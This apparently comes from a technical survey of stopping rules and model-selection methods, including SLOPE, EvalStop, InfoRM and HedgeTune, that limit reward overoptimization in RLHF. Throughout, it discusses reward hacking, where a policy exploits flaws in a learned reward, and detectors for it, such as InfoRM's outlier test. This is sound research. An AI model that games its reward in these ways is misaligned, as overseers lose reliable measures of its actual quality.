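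A uniform error bound limits how much harm the optimizer can do. If the optimizer finds settings whose validation error is lower by g, their true error is lower by at least g − 2ε, because each of the two validation errors can be wrong by at most ε. The true error must therefore fall if g is larger than 2ε. Once the remaining gain r is below 2ε, moving to the proxy's optimum could raise the true error by up to 2ε − r or lower it by up to 2ε + r.

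With ε = 1 and r = 0.5, continuing could make the result anything from 1.5 worse to 2.5 better. If errors in either direction are equally likely, continuing still makes sense. This may be why stopping early slightly increased the average test error in the experiments.

To detect when harm begins, a rule needs information about how the proxy's error changes along the optimization path. Karwowski and colleagues get this information from a bound on the direction of the reward.

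### The angle between two rewards

They consider reinforcement learning with a finite number of states and actions. Each policy takes each action in each state with some frequency, where later steps count less. The policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the frequency times the reward. If we treat the frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point, and each reward function is an arrow in the direction that increases the value fastest. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never choose at random.

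Only the part of a reward vector parallel to this solid affects comparisons between policies. Let R₁ be this part of the proxy reward, R₀ the same part of the true reward, and θ the angle between them. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Suppose optimization starts inside the solid and always moves in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. It first moves along R₁, and the true value rises too as long as θ is less than 90°. When it reaches a face, it has to slide along that face. If the new direction makes an angle of more than 90° with R₀, the true value starts to fall. Each change of direction leaves the proxy gain per unit of distance the same or lower, so a fall becomes more likely as optimization continues. The peak in true value in this model comes from the limits on what policies can do, and the error in the reward vector stays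 the same throughout.

Let φ be the angle between a step and R₁. The angle between the step and R₀ is then at most φ + θ, so the true value can't fall if φ + θ ≤ 90°, or equivalently if cos φ ≥ sin θ. The proxy gain per unit of distance is ‖R₁‖ cos φ. The rule therefore stops before the first step where

(proxy gain) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R₁‖.

At that point, the next step would reduce the value of at least one possible true reward within θ of the proxy. The paper's pseudocode reverses this inequality in its loop condition, apparently by mistake, but the formal result has it as above.

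The right-hand side, sin θ · ‖R₁‖, is the length of the error e = R₁ − R₀ when R₀ is scaled to be as close to R₁ as possible. A step of length 1 can gain at most ‖e‖ from this error, so any larger proxy gain must include some true gain. The proof for the discrepancy principle uses the same inequality to bound ⟨e, rₖ⟩ by δ‖rₖ‖. In the earlier example with a KL penalty and equally strong signal and noise, comparing the slope of the penalized reward with ‖e‖ gives a stop at t ≈ 2.9, the same point as the discrepancy principle.

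### Why the rule stops early

Suppose θ is 30°, so the threshold is half of ‖R₁‖. Optimization first moves along R₁, then slides along a face at 50° to R₁, and then reaches a second face at 70° to R₁. The proxy gain per unit of distance in these three directions is 1, 0.64 and 0.34 times ‖R₁‖, so the rule stops at the second face, where the gain first falls below the threshold.

If R₀ is tilted 30° away from the new direction, the angle between them is 100°, and a true reward of length 1 would fall by 0.17 per unit of distance. If R₀ is tilted 30° toward the new direction, the true reward would rise by 0.77. If all angles between these two are equally likely, the true reward falls in one case in six, and the average over all cases is a rise of 0.33. Karwowski and colleagues likewise say that most of the possible true rewards would keep rising after the stop.

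They also state that the rule is optimal in the worst case. A policy's guaranteed value is its lowest value under any true reward of a fixed length within θ of the proxy. If the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases, the policy at the stop is supposed to have the highest guaranteed value of any policy along the path. This is correct in the example with two faces, where the path stays in a plane and keeps bending the same way.

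In three dimensions, the rule can stop while the guaranteed value could still rise. Suppose θ is 45°, R₁ points along the first axis, and values are measured from the starting policy. The path goes from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0), (5, 2, 0) and (5.9, 2, 1). The gain per unit of distance is 1, 0.83 and 0.67 times ‖R₁‖, so the rule stops before the last step, because sin 45° is about 0.71. For true rewards of length 1, the last step would raise the guaranteed value from 2.12 to 2.59. It would lower the value under some possible rewards, but those values were already above the guaranteed value. The true reward is still guaranteed not to fall before the stop.

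Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. They created proxies by mixing the true reward with another random reward in different proportions, and optimized each proxy with increasing intensity. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points, but this never happened when they applied the rule.

However, stopping early lost an average of between 10% and 44% of true reward, depending on the type of environment. The random networks had the 10% average, but their median loss was only about 0.1%, so a minority of large losses accounts for most of the average. In the grids with a cliff, the median was over 40%. Losses were smaller when θ was small. Where the true reward would have fallen, a fitted line suggests that stopping broke even when the fall would have been about 21% of the reward's full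 range, although individual results varied widely.

These results show that the rule can prevent overoptimization, but also that using it can lose more true reward than overoptimization would. The researchers recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential.

### Applying the rules to a learned reward

No published work appears to apply the discrepancy principle directly to a learned reward, although such work could exist under another name. The two rules in this section are close enough to show what such an application would need.

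The bound 2ε + r requires a learned reward whose error is at most ε for every policy. Results on preference data usually provide something weaker. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) and similar work distinguish unlimited data, where the fitted reward approaches the true one, from finite data. With finite data, *Iterative Data Smoothing* still finds overoptimization. The proof in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) first bounds the error on the training distribution, then needs an assumption to extend the bound to other policies.

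One could instead require the bound only for policies within a fixed KL budget. In the previous section's model with 100 normal features and 100,000 comparisons between random responses, the sampling error in the average reward of any policy within a KL of 8 is at most about 0.18. If the learned weights have length 1, the best learned reward within this budget is 4. The rule would stop when the remaining gain falls to 0.18, which happens about 96% of the distance to the edge of the budget. The stopping point would therefore depend almost entirely on the budget, which developers would have to choose in some other way.

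Developers would also need to know the highest learned reward that any policy could reach. Makarova and colleagues use a Gaussian process to estimate the equivalent quantity for three to nine hyperparameters, but a language model has billions of parameters. With a KL penalty, the maximum has an exact formula, but its value can depend on responses too rare to sample.

Karwowski and colleagues avoid this problem because their rule needs only the current slope. But their measure of distance is harder to use for language models. If we treat a whole response as one action, cos θ is the correlation between the learned and true rewards over all possible responses, weighted equally. Almost all of these responses are nonsense, so the angle would mostly measure how well the two rewards agree on nonsense.

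The same proof works if both the correlation and the distance weight responses by their probability under the reference policy. The distance then grows very quickly as the policy moves towards responses that the reference policy rarely produces, so the gain per unit of distance soon falls below the threshold.

In the earlier length example, the correlation is 0.99 and sin θ is 0.14. The weighted rule stops at t ≈ 1.6, where the true reward is about 1.36, only 54% of its peak of 2.5, but a rule based on sampling error alone would have gone far past the peak.

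For a less accurate reward, the weighted rule allows very little optimization. If the learned reward is normally distributed under the reference policy and its correlation with the true reward is 0.9, the rule stops at a KL of about 0.5. Choosing the best of four responses gives a KL of 0.64, which is already past the stopping point.

Both versions need a value for θ from outside the optimization. Karwowski and colleagues could calculate it exactly because they had created the true rewards. In practice, they suggest estimating it from the learning method and the amount of training data, or from expert judgements. An overestimate makes the rule stop earlier than necessary, while an underestimate can make the result as bad as with no rule. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models could easily give too low an estimate, because it misses errors that the models share.

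## Can a balancing rule choose among policies?

The balancing principle needs only an ordered list of estimates with a noise bound for each. It does not require knowing the angle between the learned and true rewards or the highest possible learned reward. Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, applied it to estimating how good a policy is, a problem that sounds similar to deciding when to stop improving a policy.

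### Estimating a policy's value from another policy's data

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy, the target, from data gathered by another, the logging policy. For example, a company could use records of the ads its current system showed and the clicks they received to estimate how well a new system would do before deploying it. For a language model, the logging policy could be the reference policy and the data could be people's ratings of its responses.

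Importance weighting multiplies each recorded reward by the action's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. If the current system shows an ad 1% of the time and the new one would show it 50% of the time, each record of that ad counts 50 times. The resulting average is unbiased, but only about ten of every 1,000 records show that ad, so half of the estimate depends on whether those ten led to clicks.

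The direct method instead fits a model of the reward and averages its predictions over the target policy's actions. It has little variance, but the model's errors remain in the estimate. The average learned reward of a checkpoint (a policy saved during training) is such an estimate. The doubly robust method combines the two approaches by starting from the model's prediction and adding an importance-weighted average of the model's errors on the recorded data.

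Most of these methods have a setting that trades bias against variance, such as an upper limit on the weights. In ordinary prediction one would choose it by cross-validation, but here no held-out record contains the target policy's value. Su and colleagues point out that measuring an estimator's error is itself an off-policy evaluation problem.

### The SLOPE procedure

Their procedure, SLOPE ("Selection by Lepski's principle for Off-Policy Evaluation"), uses only the estimates and their confidence widths. Let v₁, …, v_M be estimates of the same value v. With high probability, the random error of the i-th estimate is at most a known width C(i). Its bias is at most B(i), which is unknown. The estimates must be ordered so that B never decreases and C never increases. C(i + 1) must also be at least κC(i) for some constant κ between 0 and 1, so that C does not fall too fast.

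Each estimate gets the interval

[vᵢ − 2C(i), vᵢ + 2C(i)].

The procedure starts with the least biased estimate and adds one interval at a time. It returns the last estimate for which all the intervals so far have a point in common. For example, let the true value be 0.50:

| Estimate | Value | Confidence width C | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.26 to 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.31 to 0.63 |
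| 3 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.36 to 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.26 to 0.34 |

The first three intervals share the range from 0.36 to 0.52. The fourth ends at 0.34, so SLOPE returns the third estimate, 0.44.

An interval contains the true value as long as the estimate's bias is no larger than C(i). If the intervals have no common point, at least one estimate must have a larger bias than that, and because of the ordering the latest one must. Su and colleagues adapt the proof of Lepskii's principle to show that

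|chosen estimate − v| ≤ 6(1 + 1/κ) · min over i of [B(i) + C(i)].

In the example, κ is 1/2, so the constant is 18. But the last step of the proof gives 6/κ, or 12, which matches the constant 6q for the balancing principle.

### How well it worked

Su and colleagues first tested SLOPE on simulated decisions where the action is a number between 0 and 1, such as a price. The logging policy almost never takes the exact action the target policy would, so the estimator uses records within some distance h of it. A larger h includes more records, but the added ones are less relevant. In theory, if the reward changes with slope at most L, SLOPE's error is of order (L · log log n/n)^(1/3). Knowing L would remove only the log log n factor.

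They compared SLOPE with seven fixed values of h, from 1/2 to 1/128, using 10 to 100,000 records and 30 repetitions per condition. They report 1,000 conditions in the text but 480 in the caption of the results figure. SLOPE did better overall than any fixed h. When it could choose only between 1/4 and 1/32, it used 1/4 for small samples and switched to 1/32 as the sample grew.

The second test was on reinforcement learning over many steps, where the importance weights multiply. If the target policy is twice as likely as the logging policy to take each of 20 actions, the weight is about a million. Weighting only the first η steps and using a fitted model for the rest limits this growth. SLOPE chose η in 106 conditions across four kinds of environment, with 100 repetitions each. It was significantly better than MAGIC, an earlier selection method, in 25% of the conditions and significantly worse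 in 16%. In a separate 22-step environment where the model was wrong only about the first two steps, SLOPE chose the best setting, η = 2, in 90% of runs with 500 episodes.

All these lists have a natural order. In *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025) argue that a correct order can be hard to establish when the candidates are different methods. They used SLOPE to choose among importance weighting, the doubly robust method and the direct method on nine datasets. It performed well at first, but worse once they changed the target policy to favor low-value actions. Importance weighting and the doubly robust method are both unbiased, so their intervals often overlapped and SLOPE mostly chose the doubly robust estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

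Cief and colleagues also argue that cross-validation can work. They estimate the target policy's value on held-out records with an unbiased method, compare each candidate estimator's result with this noisy value, and average over ten random splits. When they tuned seven estimators under 90 conditions, this method typically beat SLOPE. However, using more splits doesn't remove the sampling error in the records, and a biased check tends to select candidates with a similar bias. A second reward model fitted to the same judgements would therefore be a poor check on the first.

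### Checkpoints have different true values

SLOPE compares estimates of a single number, so it treats disagreement among them as evidence of bias. Checkpoints of a training run are different policies whose values are expected to differ, so disagreement among their estimates need not indicate bias. Cief and colleagues likewise describe choosing among policies as a completely different problem from choosing among estimators.

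In the earlier length example, the checkpoint with average length t has an average learned reward of t, with a standard error of about 0.007t, and an average true reward of t − 0.1t². The estimates for t = 1 and t = 2 are therefore 1 and 2, and their intervals don't come close to overlapping. Under SLOPE, this would imply that one of the estimates is badly biased. But most of the difference is real, since the average true reward rises from 0.9 to 1.6.

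If we treat all the checkpoints as estimates of the best policy, the balancing principle can also compare the policies themselves instead of their values. This works in the earlier model with normal features, random errors in the weights and a KL penalty of β = 0.1. If signal and noise are equally strong, the checkpoint at t has a noise error of t, and the distance between checkpoints t and s is about 1.41(s − t). With the usual constant of 4, every comparison passes and the rule keeps the reference policy. With a constant of 1, it stops at t ≈ 2.9, the same point as the discrepancy principle. But in the length example almost all the error is systematic, so the rule would detect almost no noise and run to the end.

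### Correcting the value of one checkpoint

To use SLOPE as intended, we can fix a checkpoint and compare several estimates of its value. Suppose people rate 100,000 responses from the reference policy in the length example, and each rating is the true reward plus an independent error with standard deviation 1. The doubly robust method adds a weighted average of (rating − learned reward) to the checkpoint's learned reward. This estimate is unbiased if the weights are not capped. Capping each weight at 10,000, 1,000 or 100 makes the correction smaller and less noisy. The last candidate is the learned reward alone.

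The order is correct here because the learned reward is too high for all very long responses. In the following table, every estimate equals its average, and the confidence widths are two standard errors.

| t | KL | Learned reward | True reward | Standard error with unlimited weights | SLOPE's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.05 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.66 |
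| 5 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 8,700 | 4.91 |

SLOPE removes most of the learned reward's error at t = 2, but less than 4% of it at t = 5, where the true reward peaks. A run that followed these estimates would continue past the peak.

Another selection rule wouldn't do much better with the same candidates, since none of them has a combined bias and confidence width below about 2.4 at t = 5. The average squared weight at t = 5 is exp(2 · KL), or about 72 billion. In practice the problem would also be harder to notice, because a standard error computed from the sample would miss nearly all of this uncertainty. The largest of 100,000 reference responses is usually below 4.5 standard deviations, while about 69% of the checkpoint's responses are above that.

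Best-of-n sampling is much easier to correct because its weights can't exceed n. A response's weight is n times the (n − 1)th power of the share of reference responses that score lower, so the average squared weight is only about n/2. For n = 1,000, the KL is 5.9, the learned reward is 3.24 and the true reward is 2.28. The full correction has a standard error of about 0.11, a tenth of the standard error for the tilted policy at t = 3, even though the KL is larger. This approach could therefore help choose n if people have rated enough ordinary responses.

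A balancing rule always needs one candidate whose bias is smaller than its confidence width. Importance weighting provides one if the ratings are right on average and the reference policy produces every relevant response often enough. If raters share a preference for long answers, all the corrected estimates will have the same bias and agree with one another.

### Keeping the checkpoint with the highest lower bound

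A simpler approach accepts that the checkpoints have different values. Let J(k) be the true value of checkpoint k, Ĵ(k) its estimate and w(k) a bound on the estimate's error. The rule keeps the checkpoint with the largest lower bound, Ĵ(k) − w(k). If all the bounds are correct, the true value of the checkpoint it keeps is at least

J(k) − 2w(k) for every k.

This is because the checkpoint's true value is at least its lower bound. That bound is at least the lower bound of any other checkpoint k, which is at least J(k) − 2w(k).

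If three checkpoints have estimated values of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.0, with error bounds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, their lower bounds are 0.9, 1.3 and 1.1. The second has the highest lower bound, so the rule keeps that checkpoint, and its true value is at least 1.3. The checkpoints needn't be in any particular order.

However, w has to include the bias. If it covers only random error, and the bias of checkpoint k can be as large as b(k), the guarantee weakens by b(k) plus the bias bound of the checkpoint that the rule keeps. The second term is more dangerous, because the rule tends to keep checkpoints whose value is overestimated. SLOPE can detect a biased estimate by comparing it with less biased ones, but this rule has no such comparison. In the length example, three standard errors are only about 0.02t, so the rule always keeps the last checkpoint.

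*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the errors in a fixed policy's estimated value. One part comes from the limited number of prompts and responses in the evaluation, another from limiting extreme values in the KL penalty, and the third from the reward model. With n prompts and K responses to each, its bound on the first part is a constant times

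√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2nK)),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For n = 1,000, K = 4 and δ = 5% this sum is about 0.07, and it falls to about 0.007 with 100,000 prompts. The reward model's bias stays the same. A larger evaluation with the same reward model therefore makes the lower bound more confident without making it more correct.

Bias need not rise with KL divergence, so a deduction for bias that grows with KL may not order checkpoints by their actual bias. The method in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) restricts the policy to the region where the reward model has relevant training data. It avoided overoptimization at larger KL values than those at which an ordinary KL penalty failed.

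Even without bias, a lower bound isn't always the best criterion. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), choosing the option with the highest estimate, the one with the highest upper bound, or the one with the highest lower bound are all worst-case optimal rules for a simple choice with fixed data. Lower bounds do better when good options appear often in the data. For a learned reward, this would favor lower bounds when the best checkpoint is still close to the reference policy.

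### Three errors that no method can balance at once

Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization*, study a more general choice. Given fixed data and several possible reward models, they want a policy nearly as good as the one they could find if they knew the best model in advance. The policy's loss can come from approximation error (the model can't represent the true reward), statistical complexity (the model has many parameters to estimate) and poor coverage (the data contain few examples of the actions that matter). They prove that no method can always balance all three as well as someone who knew which model to use.

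Their proof needs only two options. Suppose people have rated option A a million times and option B 100 times, with a standard deviation of 1 per rating. A's true value is −0.05, and B's is either 0 or −0.1. B's average rating has a standard error of 0.1, so the data can't reliably distinguish the two cases.

Suppose there are two models, a small one that assumes B is worth exactly 0 and estimates only A, and a large one that estimates both. If B is worth 0, the small model is correct and identifies B as the better option. If B is worth −0.1, the large model has a small loss bound because the better option, A, has a million ratings. Someone who knew which model to use would have a loss bound of at most 0.0014. Any method that has only the data must lose at least 0.0125 on average in one of the two cases, which is about nine times that bound. The ratio grows without limit as the ratings become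 more uneven.

Stopping involves the same choice. A is like staying near the reference policy, where there is plenty of data, and B is like moving towards responses that people have rarely judged. A rule that always chooses A does badly when B is better, and one that relies on the small model does badly when B is worse.

If one of the three errors can be ignored, Lee and colleagues can balance the other two. When every model can represent the true reward, it is enough to compute a lower bound for each action under each model and choose the action with the highest bound. If some models are wrong, the bound on the loss includes the sum of all the models' approximation errors, so one bad model can make the guarantee useless.

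When coverage isn't a concern, they use a version of SLOPE to evaluate each candidate policy separately and then choose the one with the highest value. The models must be nested, so that each contains all the features of the smaller ones. The loss is at most 12 times the best combination of approximation error and complexity, but that bound depends on how well the data cover the worst possible policy. Part of the bound grows with the largest ratio between a policy's probability for an action and the logging policy's. For the tilted policies in the length example, this ratio has no upper limit.

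They tested this version on simulated data with 100 features, of which 30 affected the reward, and models using between 15 and 100 features. SLOPE eventually matched the best model, but so did holding out 20% of the data and choosing the model with the lowest prediction error. The holdout method consistently did better than SLOPE when data were scarce.

Good candidate policies still have to be evaluated. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that choosing the best of several policies from fixed data is, in the worst case, as hard as estimating a policy's value. A method that always identified the better of two policies could quickly estimate a policy's value by comparing it with policies of known value, halving the possible range each time. Neighbouring checkpoints may be easier to compare than arbitrary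 policies because they share much of their error.

### Other ways to tune pessimism

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to use Lepskii's rule to set the strength of a KL penalty or an uncertainty penalty. Several recent papers tune these penalties in other ways.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the deduction from the KL penalty. If the uncertainty about a response's reward is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the penalty is β per unit of KL divergence, the policy should optimize

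μ − σ²/(2β).

With σ = 0.5, the deduction is 0.125 for β = 1 and 1.25 for β = 0.1, so a smaller β, which lets the policy move more freely, requires a larger deduction for uncertain rewards. We don't need to choose a separate constant, but we still have to choose β, and σ has to reflect the actual error, which the spread of an ensemble can understate.

*Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* adjusts how close the policy must stay to the data as training proceeds. With a single configuration for 39 datasets of recorded control tasks, it outperformed methods tuned for each dataset. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) chooses its setting by minimizing an upper bound on the loss. *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (2026) is closer to the choice Lepskii's rule makes, because it selects from a sequence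 of increasingly large policy classes. It uses cross-validation and subtracts a penalty of ln ℓ/√N for the ℓ-th class, where N is the number of observations. For the tenth class with N = 10,000, the penalty is only 0.023.

The objective matters as well as the tuning method. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) combines a KL penalty with lower bounds on the value of each action and proves that the loss shrinks quickly as the data increase. That loss is relative to the best policy for the penalized objective. If β is too large, that policy may itself stay too close to the reference policy, and the guarantee doesn't measure this.

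## Does checking against fresh judgements work better?

In the length example, 100,000 ratings of the reference policy's responses couldn't correct the learned reward at t = 5, where the true reward peaks, because the correction had a standard error of about 8,700. If people instead rate 100 responses from the t = 5 checkpoint, with the same rating noise, their average rating has a standard error of about 0.1. Fresh judgements of the current policy's responses can reveal errors that ratings of the reference policy's responses miss, but they cost money and are also noisy.

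### How many judgements it takes

Developers often measure quality by the win rate, the share of prompts for which a judge prefers the policy's response to one from a fixed opponent. The judge can be a person or a strong language model. Suppose the win rate falls from 60% at one checkpoint to 58% at a later one. With n judgements per checkpoint, the difference between the measured win rates has a standard error of

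√((0.60 · 0.40 + 0.58 · 0.42)/n) ≈ 0.70/√n.

To detect the fall 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the difference of 0.02 has to be about 2.5 standard errors. This takes about 7,500 judgements per checkpoint, or 15,000 in total. Detecting a five-point fall takes about 1,200 per checkpoint.

Having the judge compare the two checkpoints' responses with each other takes fewer judgements. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better checkpoint would win about 52.1% of these comparisons, and about 3,600 judgements are enough to distinguish that from 50%.

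A two-point fall in the win rate comes well after the peak. If the win rate started at 50%, peaked at 60% and followed the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, it would fall back to 58% at slightly more than twice the KL divergence of the peak.

Choosing between saved checkpoints takes less evidence than proving a decline. With 1,000 judgements each, the better of the two checkpoints gets the higher measured win rate about 82% of the time, so keeping the one that measures higher loses only about 0.36 points on average. Developers who can train past the peak can therefore choose a saved checkpoint afterwards, as in the two-step methods for inverse problems.

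### EvalStop

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for platforms that run many training jobs at once. The rule stops a job when the job's evaluation score has fallen twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. They tested it only in a simulator with built-in overoptimization curves, so the results don't show how often real runs follow such curves.

In the simulation, 60% of the runs on a learned reward overoptimize, meaning that the score peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through and then drops by 0.10 to 0.30 on what is effectively a 0-to-1 scale. In the other 40%, the healthy ones, the score rises throughout. The rule receives a noisy score after every 15% of the run. It stopped 99.3% of the overoptimizing runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were overoptimizing.

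Zhang and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 1.5% for EvalStop, which they describe as the share of healthy runs stopped by mistake. That calculation must include the platform's other jobs, which don't use a learned reward, because one of their comparison rules stops every run on a learned reward, healthy or not, and its reported rate is only 64.5%. Among healthy runs on a learned reward, EvalStop's rate would be about 2.3%.

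The results get worse as the evaluations get noisier. The second column below gives the number of independent judgements that would produce the same noise at a win rate near 50%.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Equivalent number of judgements | Stopped jobs that were overoptimizing | Overoptimizing runs caught | Reported false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
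| 0.03 | 280 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 39 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

The rule tolerates so much noise because the simulated drops are large. Noise of 0.05 is a quarter of a 0.20 drop. Keeping the same ratio for a 0.02 drop would require about 10,000 judgements per evaluation.

The simulated score also differs from true quality only by independent random noise. A real evaluation can favour long answers, as the learned reward does, and then its score may keep rising while quality falls. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is testing on real training records. They also warn that noise that persists from one checkpoint to the next would probably cause more false alarms.

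Waiting for two declines before stopping loses much of the possible saving. EvalStop reduced the share of computing time spent training after a job's peak from 34.5% to 26.9%. Evaluating every 5% of the run reduced this share to 17.6%. Stopping after a single decline reduced it to 19.4%, but at least a quarter of the jobs stopped this way were healthy.

### What repeated checks do to the choice

All the healthy runs in the simulator keep improving, which makes two declines in a row unlikely. But if a run has levelled off, only noise separates its scores, so any three successive scores are equally likely to come in each of the six possible orders, one of which is a double decline. The rule then has about a 52% chance of stopping the run at some point in six evaluations, 77% in ten and 97% in 20. More judgements per evaluation don't lower these chances, because the rule depends only on the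 order of the scores.

Stopping a run that has levelled off does no harm. But if a run is still improving by much less than the noise between evaluations, its scores look almost the same as those of a run that has levelled off, so the rule will often stop it too soon.

Repeated checks also inflate the score of the checkpoint that developers keep. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true win rate of 60%, and each gets 1,000 independent judgements. Each measured win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the highest of the 20 will be about 2.9 points too high on average. The next checkpoint will then seem to have declined by about that much, even though its true win rate is the same. A rule that compares each new score with the best so far must allow for this.

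Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces the problem, because some of the noise is then shared by all the scores. To report how good the chosen checkpoint is, developers need new judgements that they did not use to choose it.

### A second reward model used only for stopping

Developers could replace most of these judgements with a second reward model fitted to separate comparisons. The optimizer never uses the second model's scores, so it can't select for their random errors.

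In the earlier example with 100 features, a move of length 4 raised the learned reward by 3.58 but the true reward by 1.79. Under a second model with independent errors of the same size, the gain would be 1.79 on average, with a standard error of 0.25. Comparing the two gains would therefore show that about half of the first was false, without knowing the noise level.

The comparisons behind the second model could have improved the first one instead. Take the example with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and equally strong signal and noise, and suppose the developers have twice as many comparisons as before. If they use half for the second model, they can stop where its score minus the KL cost is highest. The approximate net true values are:

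| Use of the comparisons | Net true value |
|---|---|
| Half for the reward, half for the second model | 2.45 |
| 90% for the reward, 10% for the second model | 2.96 |
| All for the reward, full optimization | 2.50 |
| All for the reward, stopping time computed from the known noise level | 3.30 |

If the noise level is known and sampling error is the only error, the noise-based rule is the best of these because it needs no separate data. A small second model is still better than no second model. Splitting the data in half does no better than fitting one good reward and optimizing it fully.

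A second model is less useful for detecting errors that both models share. In the length example, two models fitted to comparisons of ordinary responses would both learn that longer is better, so the second score would rise for the whole run. If the two models' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.9, the second model repeats 90% of the first one's error on average.

To detect shared errors, the second model needs comparisons of the current policy's outputs, labelled by judges who don't share those errors. No published experiment seems to have tested a second model's score purely as a stopping signal. The closest test uses a second model's internal representation rather than its score.

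### Outliers inside a reward model

InfoRM, presented at a conference in 2024, is a reward model that compresses each response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Training favors vectors that predict human preferences and penalizes them for retaining other information about the response. In October 2025, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* added a statistical test for reward hacking, in which responses score well by exploiting flaws in the reward.

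The test first computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the vectors for responses from the starting policy. For a new response with vector s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

This measures how unusual the vector is, with each direction scaled by its normal variation. If the starting vectors follow a normal distribution with k coordinates, d² has a chi-square distribution with mean k. The test flags a response if the chance of a d² at least that large under this distribution is below a threshold such as 0.01. With that threshold and k = 128, it flags responses with d² above about 168. The share of flagged responses is called the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP). It should be about 1% at the start, and optimization stops when it rises sharply.

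The statistic resembles the squared residual in the discrepancy principle, since both compare a sum of squares with what noise would produce. But a large d² shows only that the policy has moved. If length were one of the 128 coordinates in the length example, the MOP would be about 4% at t = 3, 21% at t = 5 and 99% at t = 10. These values would be the same if longer answers really were better throughout.

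The rule therefore depends on good responses staying near the starting distribution while bad ones move away from it. The researchers found this pattern with four language models and 15 datasets. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation didn't reliably indicate reward hacking.

GPT-4 (the 1106-preview version) labelled which responses were hacked. Its instructions listed three faults: heavy repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question. They left out other faults, such as confident false answers. GPT-4 also judged the comparisons behind the win rates, with each pair shown in both orders. Any bias it has could affect both the evidence for the detector and the measured benefit.

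With Llama 2 7B as the policy, GPT-4 compared training on InfoRM with training on a standard reward model:

| Prompts | InfoRM won | Tie | InfoRM lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 58.5% | 27.6% | 13.9% |
| Harmlessness | 63.6% | 28.8% | 7.6% |

When the standard model had a KL penalty, InfoRM's advantage was much smaller on harmlessness prompts (34.9% wins, 28.4% losses) but larger on helpfulness prompts (64.4% wins, 9.9% losses). With a different language model, Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM did worse than the penalized standard model on harmlessness prompts (29.7% wins, 37.8% losses). Penalizing the Mahalanobis distance during training improved InfoRM. With Llama 2 7B, the version with this penalty won 39.2% of harmlessness comparisons against plain InfoRM and lost 16.3%.

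These win rates measure the benefit of a better reward model and a better penalty, not of a stopping rule. In a separate test, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B with the standard reward model and used the MOP to decide when to stop. On two datasets, this did substantially better than training to the end, and better than a KL penalty. They report the win rates for this test only in a chart. They also don't give the MOP value that triggers a stop, so others can't apply the rule directly.

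This test used InfoRM as a second model whose only role was to decide when to stop, although both models learned from the same comparisons. The result suggests that a second model can help even without separate data if it represents responses differently.

### Choosing n with HedgeTune

Best-of-n sampling has no training run to stop, but developers still have to choose n. HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, does this with a set of responses that have both a learned and a true reward. It converts each learned reward into its percentile u among ordinary responses. The response that best-of-n selects has percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the average true reward is

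∫ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, from 0 to 1,

where r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u. HedgeTune finds the n at which the derivative of this expression is zero. In Khalaf and colleagues' toy example, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so the best responses are near the 92nd percentile and the very highest scores are misleading. If the maximum of r is 1, the average true reward is 0.19 for n = 1, 0.68 for n = 12 or 13 and 0.32 for n = 80.

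The same ratings work for every n, so developers need to collect them only once. The method assumes that the average true reward has at most one peak, which isn't always the case. Khalaf and colleagues also report numerical instability for soft best-of-n. Their alternative, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If the learned rewards are uniformly distributed, this closely approximates exponential tilting, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 larger for the same average learned reward.

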